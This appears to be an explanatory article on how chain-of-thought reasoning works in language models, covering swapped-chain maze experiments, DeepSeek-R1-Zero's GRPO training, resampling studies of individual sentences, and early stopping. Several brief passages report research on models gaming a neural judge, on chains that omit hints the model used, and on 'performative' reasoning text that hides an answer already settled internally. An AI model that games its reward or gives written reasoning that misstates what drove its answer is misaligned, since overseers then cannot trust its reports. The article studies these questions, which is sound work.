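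One network trained on 500,000 mazes with their correct chains. Another trained on the same mazes and solutions, but with each maze paired with the chain of a different maze. On new mazes of the same type, the first network solved 79.9% and the second 83.3%, while a network trained on solutions alone solved 10.0%. None of the second network's chains was a valid search of the maze it was given. On mazes with randomly placed walls, a network trained on that type with correct chains solved 56.2%, and one trained with swapped chains solved 89.1%.

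When the researchers mixed the two kinds of chain, accuracy fell as the swapped share grew, then recovered as that share approached 100%. They conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. Later reward training widened the gap on the original type of maze, bringing accuracy to 89.6% with correct chains and 99.5% with swapped ones. On the randomly walled mazes, reward training raised the accuracy of the network with correct chains to 89.1%, but the share of its correct solutions that followed a valid chain fell from 81% to 43%.

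A swapped chain may work like a long row of dots, giving the network extra computation to find the path internally. Or it may help mainly during training, since every swapped chain is still a valid search of some maze and the network could learn from it how cells and distances relate. The accuracy figures are compatible with both explanations.

The maze experiments show that a chain can raise accuracy a great deal without describing a solution, so better answers alone don't prove that the text is a derivation. They are weak evidence of how often this happens in large models. The maze networks had a vocabulary of 944 tokens and one task, and the researchers supplied the irrelevant chains. A large model starts from human text in which steps normally bear on the conclusion, and reward training then favours chains that lead to correct answers. Valmeekam and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B,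 which had already trained on general text, and describe the results as largely consistent. They acknowledge that its unknown training data makes that test hard to interpret.

### The chain as stored state

In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) propose treating the text, which need not be a derivation, as stored state, much as a computer program stores what it needs for its next step. They compare the model to a person at a whiteboard whose memory disappears every ten seconds. In each interval, the person can read the board and add one word. The person will write whatever is useful for continuing, so an observer may find the board incomplete or misread it.

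Their example uses the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which a fixed rule produces each number from all the earlier ones. A program that has stored 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 can compute the next number, 42. It needs the stored numbers, but they don't explain the rule. The program would work just as well if it added ten to every number before storing it and subtracted ten before using it. The stored numbers would then be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24. By analogy, a phrase such as "I need to reconsider this approach" might have a function in the model's computation that differs from its meaning in English.

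Filler fits this account less well. A row of dots is the same for every problem, so the intermediate values that Brauer and colleagues found there were in the network's internal results, not in the tokens. As Levy and colleagues would point out, the network can always recompute those results from the question and the dots, but no method could decode them from the dots alone. Finding out what the model worked out requires looking inside the network, which Brauer and colleagues show is sometimes possible. Without being told the correct values, their decoding method recovered 82% to 94% of the intermediate values on their four kinds of task.

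Levy and colleagues also state without qualification that reasoning tokens are not a faithful explanation of the computation, but the evidence supports only the weaker claim that they often aren't. When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its steps for a system of equations, each intermediate value became readable inside the network just before the model wrote it down. On that task, the written steps matched the values the network was using.

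Chains can still omit things that affected the answer. According to Brauer and colleagues' summary, Chen and colleagues (2025) put hints into reasoning models' prompts and checked whether the chains mentioned the hints the models used. In many settings they did so less than 20% of the time, though in others the rate was much higher. A model can easily use a hint without writing anything down. Emmons and colleagues argue that hiding is much harder when the model can't do the task without a chain, because the necessary results then have to appear in the chain in some form.

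### What the instruction contributes

Part of the gain from a chain may come from asking for it, since Sin and colleagues improved answers merely by telling models to justify them afterwards. Their average gain of 15.6% looks large because it is relative. Llama-3.1 8B went from 1.44% to 2.88% on problems from a hard mathematics tournament, which counts as a 100% gain. Most of the absolute gains were a few points or less, though Claude Haiku 4.5 gained almost 10 points on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks. In some cases accuracy fell. It is unclear why the instruction works. One possible reason is that answers with a justification are more often correct in the text models learn from.

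Fine-tuning strengthened the effect. After the researchers trained ten open models to justify given answers, without training them on the answers themselves, the models' direct answers improved in 91% of the combinations of model and test.

The instruction's effect is too small to explain the largest gains from chains. On the school mathematics test GSM8K, promising a justification changed the accuracy of the ten open models by between −1.7 and +2.2 points, whereas written steps had raised PaLM's accuracy by 39 points.

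## DeepSeek-R1-Zero: how reward training makes chains longer and more useful

Reward training makes useful chains more common. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is an unusually clear case, because DeepSeek trained it without any worked solutions to imitate.

### The experiment

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) starts from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters. Developers usually fine-tune such a model on worked solutions before reward training. The DeepSeek team skipped this stage because they suspected that human ways of reasoning might limit what the model could discover. In a fixed prompt, they instructed the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another, but they didn't tell it how to reason.

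A program computed two rewards for each response and added them with equal weight. The accuracy reward depended only on the result, which the program checked by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or running submitted code on test cases. The format reward depended on whether the reasoning was between its tags. Neither reward measured the quality of the reasoning steps. The team also avoided using a neural network as a judge, because models in large-scale training tend to learn to get high scores from such a judge without solving the problem.

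The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* describes DeepSeek's collection of reasoning problems, which had about 26,000 questions in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic. The collection contained no mathematical proofs, because a program can't easily check whether a proof is correct. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 responses per question.

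Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with single attempts, and majority voting raised it to 86.7%. DeepSeek-AI's preprint *DeepSeek-R1*, published in January 2025, eight months before the *Nature* version, gave 71.0% for single attempts but the same starting and voting figures. The score on GPQA Diamond also differs, at 73.3% in the preprint and 75.8% in *Nature*, while the scores on MATH-500 (500 competition problems) and two programming tests are identical. These differences are too small to affect the conclusion.

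The starting score of 15.6% makes the gain look larger than it would against a conventionally trained model, because a base model has had no training in answering questions. DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary chat model built on the same base, scored 39.2%. The 2024 problems were also public before the base model's training cutoff. DeepSeek removed passages that shared ten-word sequences with test questions but acknowledges that paraphrases may have survived. The later DeepSeek-R1 still solved 75% of the 2025 AIME, which was newer than the model.

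R1-Zero improved most on hard problems. It quickly reached 90% to 95% accuracy on the easier levels of the MATH problems and stayed there, while its accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90% over the whole run.

Responses grew throughout training, from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Guo and colleagues attribute this to "intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications", but they report one external change. At step 8,200, they raised the maximum response length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536. Accuracy and length both jumped at that point, presumably because the old limit had cut off some chains before they reached an answer. The higher limit can't explain the growth before step 8,200.

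R1-Zero's chains were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For DeepSeek-R1, the model meant for users, the team first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of edited chains, then alternated between reward training and further fine-tuning. R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, barely more than R1-Zero. R1's conversational style, with its frequent use of "I", comes from the edited chains, so R1-Zero is better evidence of what the reward alone produces.

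### One step of GRPO

The training algorithm is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It works as follows:

1. The model samples a group of responses to the same question.
2. A program gives each response a reward, *r*.
3. The program compares each response with its group by computing the advantage A = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation, where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards.
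4. Training changes the network's weights so that the tokens of responses with a positive advantage become more probable and those of responses with a negative advantage less probable. Every token in a response has the same advantage.

Suppose 2 of 8 responses are correct, and a correct response gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.433. A correct response has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and a wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The advantages total +3.46 for the two correct responses and −3.46 for the six wrong ones, so they sum to zero.

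| Correct responses out of 8 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

Training therefore strongly reinforces a rare success. If all eight responses are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group contributes nothing, so the model starts learning from a problem only once it occasionally solves it. Larger groups are more likely to contain both right and wrong responses. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often uses far more samples per question than related methods, because the advantage depends entirely on comparison with the other responses.

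Two further terms keep the changes small. The first compares the new probability of the sampled text with its probability when the model wrote it. Once the ratio leaves a set range around 1, pushing it further brings no gain. With a range of 0.8 to 1.2, for example, raising a token's probability from 10% to above 12% brings no further gain. The second term penalizes moving away from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek replaced this copy with the current model every 400 steps, so R1-Zero could still move far from its starting point over the run.

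An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), usually trains a second network of similar size to predict the final reward from an unfinished response. DeepSeek argues in the supplement that this is especially hard for long chains, in which the model may later revise or contradict what it has written. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves the memory and computation the second network would need.

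### How a reward for the answer can favour checking

GRPO doesn't directly reward checking, but it can still make checks more common. Suppose that at some point in a problem, the model checks its result in 20% of its attempts. Attempts with a check end correctly 45% of the time, and the others 20%. The overall success rate is 0.2 × 0.45 + 0.8 × 0.20 = 25%, as in the group of eight above.

An attempt with a check then has an average advantage of (0.45 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +0.46, and an attempt without one has an average advantage of (0.20 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.12. Over many groups, the words that begin a check become more probable, even though more than half of the attempts that contain them fail. Abandoning a failing method and trying another becomes more common in the same way, if it raises the chance of a correct answer.

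Rewarding a whole response is imprecise, because a correct response's irrelevant remarks also become more probable. Over many samples these effects tend to cancel out, since the same remarks also occur in wrong responses. But useful habits such as checking an answer or making a second attempt take extra text, and neither of R1-Zero's rewards penalized length, so chains can grow longer simply because the model picks up these habits.

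The wording of R1-Zero's chains changed in line with this explanation. Three experts chose ten words that suggest reflection, including "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and their combined count rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. These are counts, not rates per thousand tokens, so longer responses explain at least some of the rise. The spikes in "wait" came around when DeepSeek doubled the length limit.

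In one chain from the middle of training, the model was solving √(a − √(a + x)) = x. It squared both sides, arrived at a fourth-degree equation, wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back to the original equation. The model clearly backtracked, but its words alone are not evidence of a sudden insight. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, peer reviewers' comments led DeepSeek to describe the model in less human terms.

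The finished DeepSeek-R1 also wrote more when problems were harder. On 2024 math contest problems, it used fewer than 7,000 reasoning tokens for simple ones and more than 18,000 for the most difficult. GPT-4o, which has no such training, gained little from extra attempts: a majority vote among 64 responses raised its accuracy on the AIME only from 9.3% to 13.4%. DeepSeek explains that separate attempts can't build on one another, whereas later parts of a chain can correct earlier ones. The two models differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate this effect.

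### Habits a base model needs beforehand

Reward training can strengthen a habit only if it already occurs in some of the sampled responses. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) investigated which habits matter. They gave two small base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the same reward training on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

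Both models started with similarly low accuracy. After about 30 training steps, Qwen's responses became much longer and more accurate, and it finished at about 60%. Llama reached only 30%. The researchers had another language model search the responses for four habits:

- verification, which means checking an intermediate result
- backtracking, which means dropping an approach that isn't working
- setting subgoals
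- backward chaining, which means working from the target back to the given numbers.

Before reward training, Qwen showed all four behaviors more often than Llama. A much larger Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, showed more of them than the small Llama but still rarely backtracked.

To test whether the habits caused the difference, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on Countdown chains that showed them, then repeated the reward training. Llama now matched or exceeded Qwen. It did just as well when every example solution was wrong, as long as the examples showed the habits. When the examples instead contained placeholder tokens of the same total length, Llama stayed at about 30% to 35%. So neither extra tokens nor correct examples were enough to explain the improvement on this puzzle.

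The evidence is strongest for backtracking. All five sets of examples with habits included backtracking, and one contained no other habit. None included verification, subgoals or backward chaining without it. After Llama had learned all four habits, reward training strengthened backtracking and verification and weakened subgoals and backward chaining. This may be partly because trying combinations and rejecting them is a good way to play Countdown.

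Because examples from the same puzzle are a rather direct form of help, Gandhi and colleagues also continued Llama's pretraining on general mathematical web pages, selected to contain more of the four habits. Llama then improved along the same path as Qwen during reward training. A model can therefore learn the habits that reward training later strengthens from ordinary text about mathematics.

Late in training, Qwen often stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one combination after another until one worked. It still checked its results, but without the words that normally signal a check. Counting those words can therefore underestimate how often a model checks its results, as well as overestimate it.

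DeepSeek-V3-Base had some of these habits before reward training. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave it 500 questions from the MATH set with R1-Zero's prompt. Its responses contained many signs of reflection, including the words "Aha" and "wait". In one answer about Pascal's triangle, it wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." R1-Zero reflected more often, so training seems to have made an existing habit more common. This alone doesn't show whether the model became able to solve new problems. Liu and colleagues also found that R1-Zero's responses with reflection weren't necessarily more accurate. This may be partly because difficult questions call for more reflection and also produce more wrong answers.

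The base model may have picked up these habits from its pretraining text, which included a lot of mathematics and code. DeepSeek acknowledges that some web pages in that text contained answers written by OpenAI's models. To rule out copying from earlier reasoning models, the team trained Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, before o1. After about 10,000 steps of reward training, it solved 22.3% of the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the conventionally tuned version. Reward training can evidently work without examples from a reasoning model, although this result is far below R1-Zero's.

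Reward training worked less well on smaller base models. In DeepSeek's early experiments, models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters made no meaningful progress on the AIME and began to repeat themselves as their responses grew longer. Qwen2.5-32B reached 47.0% on the AIME after more than 10,000 steps of reward training, but the same base model reached 72.6% when DeepSeek instead fine-tuned it on chains from R1. DeepSeek concludes that reward training needs a large base model. The Countdown results suggest that size is only part of the explanation, because two models of the same size performed very differently until one was taught the habits it lacked.

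### Length as an artefact of the training formula

Liu and colleagues argue that some of the growth in length may come from the training formula. In its usual form, GRPO divides each response's contribution by the number of tokens in the response. For example, if two wrong responses both have an advantage of −0.58, each token is weighted by −0.00058 in a 1,000-token response but only by −0.000058 in a 10,000-token one. Training therefore discourages long wrong responses less strongly, so the model's wrong answers tend to get longer. Among correct responses, the same division favours short ones.

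Dividing by the standard deviation introduces a different bias. It gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never solves, because their rewards vary least. In the table above, the difference between a correct and a wrong response is 3.02 when one of the eight is correct but 2 when four are.

Liu and colleagues' corrected version, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), leaves out both divisions. With 2 correct responses out of 8, each token of a correct response gets +0.75 and each token of a wrong one gets −0.25, regardless of the response's length. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH questions with each version. Responses became longer under both as the reward rose. Under ordinary GRPO they kept growing even as the reward improved more slowly, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On five mathematics tests, wrong responses were much shorter with Dr.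 GRPO, and accuracy was no lower.

The artefact thus accounts for part of the growth in these experiments, particularly in wrong answers, but not all of it. The corrected method also worked on a larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which reached 43.3% on the 2024 AIME after 27 hours of training on eight graphics processors.

Experiments with PPO can also have this problem. PPO's formula doesn't divide by length, but Liu and colleagues found that all five of the popular open-source implementations they examined do. One was verl, the software library Gandhi and colleagues used. The bias may have affected how long the responses in their Countdown experiments became, but it is less likely to explain the difference in accuracy, because both models were trained with the same code.

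It is less certain how much the artefact contributed to R1-Zero's long chains. The formula that Guo and colleagues published treats each response as a whole and shows no division by length, but DeepSeek's code may have differed. DeepSeek describes another way the algorithm affects length. PPO typically subtracts a penalty at every token for departing from the reference model, and these penalties add up, so a long response can incur a larger total penalty than a short one. GRPO applies its penalty differently, so it doesn't discourage long responses in this way.

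Later work supports the view that the division affects length more than accuracy. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training only on correct responses with training only on wrong ones, and accuracy trends were the same under GRPO and the corrected version. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), a method for teaching models to use tools in mathematics, still uses the original formula, which divides by both the length and the standard deviation.

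## Cutting and resampling chains: how the answer's probability moves

If a habit such as checking raises the chance of a correct answer, reward training strengthens it. Researchers can measure that chance partway through a chain by cutting the text off and recording which answers the model gives from there.

Researchers get an answer from an unfinished chain in one of two ways. In forced answering, they add a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is" to make the model answer at once. In resampling, they let the model continue from the cut many times and count how often it reaches each answer. Resampling estimates p(y|x,z), the probability of answer y given the question x and the text z before the cut. Forced answering measures how likely each answer is without further reasoning, which can be very different. Repeating either measurement after every sentence gives a curve of each answer's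 probability along the chain.

### The effect of one sentence

Suppose a model's chain contains the sentence "Let me draw a diagram instead", and the model only gives two answers to the problem, 12 (correct) and 15 (wrong). A researcher lets the model continue 100 times from just after this sentence, and 80 of the continuations end in 12. The researcher also lets it continue 100 times from just before the sentence, so it has to write a new one, and 60 end in 12.

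The apparent gain of 20 points underestimates the sentence's effect, because the model proposed a diagram again in half of the continuations that started before the sentence. Only the other half show what happens without the idea.

| Continuations | Number | End in 12 | End in 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From after the sentence | 100 | 80% | 20% |
| From before it, with a diagram again | 50 | 80% | 20% |
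| From before it, with a different idea | 50 | 40% | 60% |

The better estimate is therefore 80% − 40%, or 40 percentage points. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) make the same correction in *Thought Anchors*. They use a second model to score how similar each new sentence is in meaning to the original, and keep only the continuations where the two differ enough.

Most problems allow many wrong answers, so Bogdan and colleagues compare the whole distributions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each answer, it multiplies the probability without the sentence by the logarithm of the ratio of that probability to the probability with the sentence, then adds up the results. In the example, this gives 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.2) = 0.38. Two identical distributions would give 0. A sentence that makes the correct answer less likely can score as high as one that makes it more likely.

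### Planning and backtracking

Bogdan and colleagues studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on chains from R1. They ran it ten times on each of 1,000 MATH problems and chose ten hard ones that it solved 25% to 75% of the time. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect chain. The 20 chains averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. The researchers sampled 100 continuations at every sentence and left out the part of each chain after which more than 98% of continuations gave the same answer.

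A language model sorted the sentences by function. About a third were calculations, 20% recalled facts, 16% stated a plan, and 14% expressed doubt or backtracked. With forced answering, calculations changed the distribution of answers most. With resampling, plans and sentences that expressed doubt or backtracked had more influence than calculations or recalled facts. Once the model has written a plan to convert a number to decimal, it will nearly always do the conversion, so resampling the calculation hardly changes where the chain ends. But under forced answering, the model has to answer immediately and can't use a result it hasn't worked out.

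One problem is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. Between sentences 6 and 12, the share of continuations that reached the correct answer fell steadily. In sentence 13 the model began to convert the number to decimal, and the share rose sharply. The conversion gave 419,430, which takes 19 binary digits. The model noted the conflict with its earlier answer, checked its arithmetic, and in sentence 66 explained that leading zeros don't count.

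Forced answering missed this turning point. At sentence 13 the model had chosen a better method but had not yet carried it out, so its forced answers were still wrong.

Resampling also shows how one sentence makes a later one more likely. In another problem, the model had to find how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs to number the pages of a 488-page book. It arrived at 89 and wrote "Wait, that seems quite a large difference." This remark made several later checking sentences each 25 to 32 percentage points more likely. The chain still ended with 89 instead of the correct 90, because the model had counted 48 fours in the units place instead of 49.

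The results for each kind of sentence were similar on a second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Both experiments used the same ten problems, which the researchers chose because their outcome was uncertain. Single sentences probably matter less on problems that a model almost always or almost never solves. Individual measurements are also noisy, since a share near 50% estimated from 100 continuations can easily be off by ten points. The averages for each kind of sentence are more reliable than the score of any one sentence.

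### Information peaks

A different method uses the network's internal states as it writes. The mutual information between two quantities is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. In *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) estimated the mutual information between the network's internal state at each token and its internal state when it read the correct solution. They tested six reasoning models on problems from the MATH training set.

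The estimate stayed low for most tokens and rose abruptly at a few. Qian and colleagues used a standard outlier rule to count a token as a peak if its value was well above most others in the chain. Between 0.5% and 5% of tokens qualified, depending on the model. When they translated the internal states at the peaks back into words, they mostly got "So", "Hmm", "Wait" and similar expressions. The corresponding models without reasoning training had lower values on average and less pronounced peaks.

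Qian and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the error rate. If the internal states together provide I bits of information about an answer whose uncertainty is H bits, the best predictor using those states is wrong at most (H − I)/2 of the time. For four equally likely answers, H is 2 bits, so 1.5 bits of information would keep the error rate at or below 25%. The limit depends on the total information over the chain, so it doesn't imply that the peaks supply most of it.

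To test whether the words matter, the researchers prevented the models from writing them. Accuracy on mathematics tests fell markedly, while blocking the same number of other, randomly chosen tokens had little effect. This agrees with Bogdan and colleagues' results, since "Wait" often begins a backtracking sentence. But "So" is also very common, and blocking common words presumably lowers accuracy more than blocking rare ones. The experiment is therefore better evidence that models need these words than that they need them because of the information peaks.

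### How much the first steps decide

In *Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation*, Legrand, Kardos and colleagues (2026) argue that early steps largely decide whether a chain ends correctly. They used small Qwen and Llama models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, which write steps when asked but are not reasoning models. They calculated the model's self-certainty at each step, which is high when the model concentrates its next-token probabilities on a few candidates. Chains that ended correctly had higher self-certainty from the first steps onward. This is only a correlation, and easy problems could produce both high certainty and correct answers.

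In their second experiment, they intervened in the chain by having a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model write 16 candidates for each step and keeping the one with the highest self-certainty. On 100 problems from MATH-500, accuracy peaked when they did this only within the first five steps and then let the model continue normally. Accuracy fell when they did it at every step.

Choosing a good start helped, as one would expect if early plans determine the later calculations. Later steps may still matter, because the experiment chose among them by self-certainty, which may be a poor guide. A model can assign high certainty to a wrong step, and always choosing the most certain continuation may also remove the expressions of doubt that lead a model to correct itself.

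### Chains that lead to a wrong answer

A chain can also make a wrong answer more likely, sometimes without any obvious mistake. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that covers many academic subjects. The model answered each question 100 times with a misleading hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)," and 100 times without it. They selected 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of responses giving the hinted wrong answer by more than ten percentage points. For each question, they picked a chain that reached this answer without mentioning the hint.

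They then cut each chain after every sentence, attached the part before the cut to the same question without the hint, and sampled 100 continuations. The model gave the wrong answer more often when it received more of the chain, even without the hint. The share of wrong answers usually rose gradually, without a jump at any one sentence.

Some rise was inevitable, because the researchers had chosen chains that ended in the wrong answer. The gradual shape is more informative, because the curve would have jumped if the chain had contained one glaring error or had only announced the hinted answer at the end. Macar and colleagues conclude that the hint slightly biased many small decisions, such as which fact to recall. The hint also made the model less likely to reconsider, and "Wait" appeared 30% less often in chains written with a hint.

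When Macar and colleagues remove a sentence from a chain, the model often writes the same idea again later, so a single removal can make an important idea look unimportant. They therefore resample repeatedly until the idea stays out of the chain. In decision-making tasks, sentences written by hand or copied from other chains changed the outcome less than sentences with a similar meaning that the model had produced itself at that point. Resampling avoids such outside text, but it takes a lot of computation. Analysing one chain of 144 sentences, with 100 continuations for each sentence, takes 14,400 runs.

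### When the answer settles

Much of a chain may come after its answer has stopped changing. *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* (Liu and Wang, 2025) located this point by forcing an answer after each sentence and noting when it matched all later ones. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the answer most often settled near the start of the chain on simple factual questions, around 80% of the way through on GSM8K and MATH-500, and near 90% on GPQA Diamond and the AIME.

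A more recent measurement on MATH-500 puts this point much earlier. Brown, Fu and Russell (2026), in *Settle*, found that 87.8% of chains from Qwen3-4B reached a correct answer early and never changed it. In half of these chains, the answer appeared within the first 21% of the text. The two studies' results differ partly because Brown and colleagues' figure leaves out chains that settled on a wrong answer. Chain length probably matters too. Qwen3-4B wrote about 4,200 tokens per problem and the other model about 2,000, so a similar amount of necessary work would make up a smaller share of Qwen3-4B's chains.

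A model's first correct answer is not always the one it settles on. In a problem about a pie chart, Qwen3-4B's forced answer was the correct 107 degrees after 1,235 tokens, then changed to 106, and returned to 107 for good after 1,573 tokens. *TRACES* (Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues, 2026) reports that in chains with a correct result, the correct answer first appears within the first third of the steps on average. The model may settle on that answer only later. After the correct answer first appeared, the models wrote fewer steps that restated the problem or recalled definitions, and more that checked results or stated conclusions.

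Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared easy and hard questions in two much larger models, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. They tried to predict each model's final choice from a partial chain in three ways:

- with a probe, a small classifier trained to read the answer from the network's internal states
- by forcing an answer
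- with another language model, which read the text so far and reported whether it had committed to an answer.

On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the beginning, long before the answer was apparent from the text. On GPQA Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the rates at which the probe's and the text reader's accuracy rose during the chain. The contrast between the benchmarks was clearest for R1, with a difference of 0.417 on MMLU but only 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. For gpt-oss-120b, the differences were 0.435 and 0.227.

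In 215 of 522 chains that R1 wrote for MMLU questions, the probe was at least 90% confident in one answer from the first step to the last. One question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times, while the probe's confidence didn't change. Boppana and colleagues call such text performative. R1 expressed doubt or a sudden realisation less than half as often in these chains as in the others, so these expressions partly reflected real uncertainty.

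Early confidence can also be wrong. When asked what a line of code prints in Python 3, R1 first leaned towards the Python 2 answer, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90%. At step 38 the chain turned to the difference between the two versions, and the probe's prediction changed to the correct answer. Stopping the chain as soon as confidence reached 90% would have given the wrong answer.

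### What early stopping saves

If the answer has settled, stopping the chain saves tokens without changing the result, but it is hard to recognise that point without seeing the rest of the chain. Liu and Wang tried a simple rule that stops the model once several forced answers in a row are identical. They also trained a small network to predict from the model's internal states whether the answer would change again. Brown and colleagues trained the language model itself to write its end-of-reasoning token at points where its answer had settled.

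| Stopping method and model | Test | Accuracy without and with early stopping | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated answers, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (Liu and Wang) | Factual questions | 35.0% → 38.4% | 36.7% |
| | MATH-500 | 91.0% → 55.0% | 74.7% |
| | AIME 2024 | 73.3% → 13.3% | 82.0% |
| Separate predictor, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (Liu and Wang) | Factual questions | 35.0% → 38.0% | 47.7% |
| | MATH-500 | 91.0% → 90.0% | 17.2% |
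| | GPQA Diamond | 33.3% → 30.3% | 18.1% |
| Trained end token, Qwen3-4B (Brown and colleagues) | MATH-500 | 95.2% → 94.7% | 39.9% |
| | GPQA Diamond | 55.6% → 55.9% | 13.2% |
| | AMC 2023 | 93.4% → 90.8% | 35.6% |

The simple rule worked on factual questions but lost a lot of accuracy on hard mathematics. A model that has to answer before it has done the work may give the same wrong guess several times in a row, so repetition doesn't necessarily mean it has settled on an answer. Both trained methods avoided most of this loss, but they saved much less on GPQA Diamond than on their easiest tests.

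Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 once their probe's confidence was high enough, and used the probe's prediction as the answer. This kept 97% of the original accuracy with 68% fewer tokens on MMLU and 50% fewer on GPQA Diamond.

Brown and colleagues' results suggest why models continue for so long. They compared pairs of chains at points where both were equally long and the forced answer was correct in both, but would later change in only one. Before the training, the probability of the end token distinguished the two no better than chance. Afterwards, it was higher for the stable answer in about 70% of pairs. The training also teaches the model to stop on wrong answers that have settled, because the rest of the recorded chain never corrected them.

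Text after the answer settles is redundant only in hindsight, because the outcome of a check is still open when the model starts it. In the binary-digits problem, a second calculation corrected the answer, but rechecking an easier problem would only have used up tokens.

### Predictable and unpredictable tokens

In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026) try to identify redundant text from the probabilities the model gave its own tokens. They compare each token's log probability with the average for the same response, and treat tokens above the average as likely core reasoning and those below it as likely filler.

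Of four uses of "Wait" examined in one chain, two came within the first 103 tokens, scored above average and introduced useful corrections. The other two came after token 570 and scored far below average. In the last one, the model questioned a step it had already confirmed and used about 700 tokens doing so.

The researchers then built this score into GRPO. Their version protects the more predictable stretches of a correct response and discourages the rest once the response exceeds a length limit. On four mathematics tests, the average response of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 6,252 tokens to 1,476, and its accuracy rose slightly, from 61.9% to 62.7%. Another variant averaged 2,313 tokens and reached 68.3%.

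The training clearly removed a lot of unnecessary text, but the test conditions favoured short chains. Responses were limited to 8,192 tokens, and the original model averaged 7,737 on the AIME, so it probably reached the limit on many problems before answering.

A token's probability also doesn't measure its effect on the answer. When Bogdan and colleagues resampled their chains, the model replaced plans and expressions of doubt with something different more often than any other kind of sentence. These sentences were therefore among the least predictable in the chain, yet they had the most influence on the final answer.

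## Hundreds of attempts per problem: does training add answers or concentrate them?

A model that answers more questions correctly after reward training may have learned to solve new problems, or it may only have become more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. In the second case, which researchers call sharpening, training shifts probability towards responses that were already likely under the base model and adds no new ones. To tell the two apart, researchers give the model hundreds of attempts at each problem, before and after training.

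### Counting one success in many attempts

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of solving it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The expected pass@k is the average of this chance over all problems.

In an invented example, a test has two problems. The base model solves each in 2% of its attempts, so its pass@1 is 2%, but its pass@256 is 1 − 0.98^256, or 99.4%. After training, the model solves the first problem in 90% of its attempts and never solves the second. Its pass@1 rises to 45%, and its pass@256 falls to 50%.

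| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 45.0% |
| 8 | 14.9% | 50.0% |
| 35 | 50.7% | 50.0% |
| 256 | 99.4% | 50.0% |

The base model overtakes the trained one at 35 attempts. The trained model is still the better choice for a single answer, although it can no longer solve a problem that the base model could.

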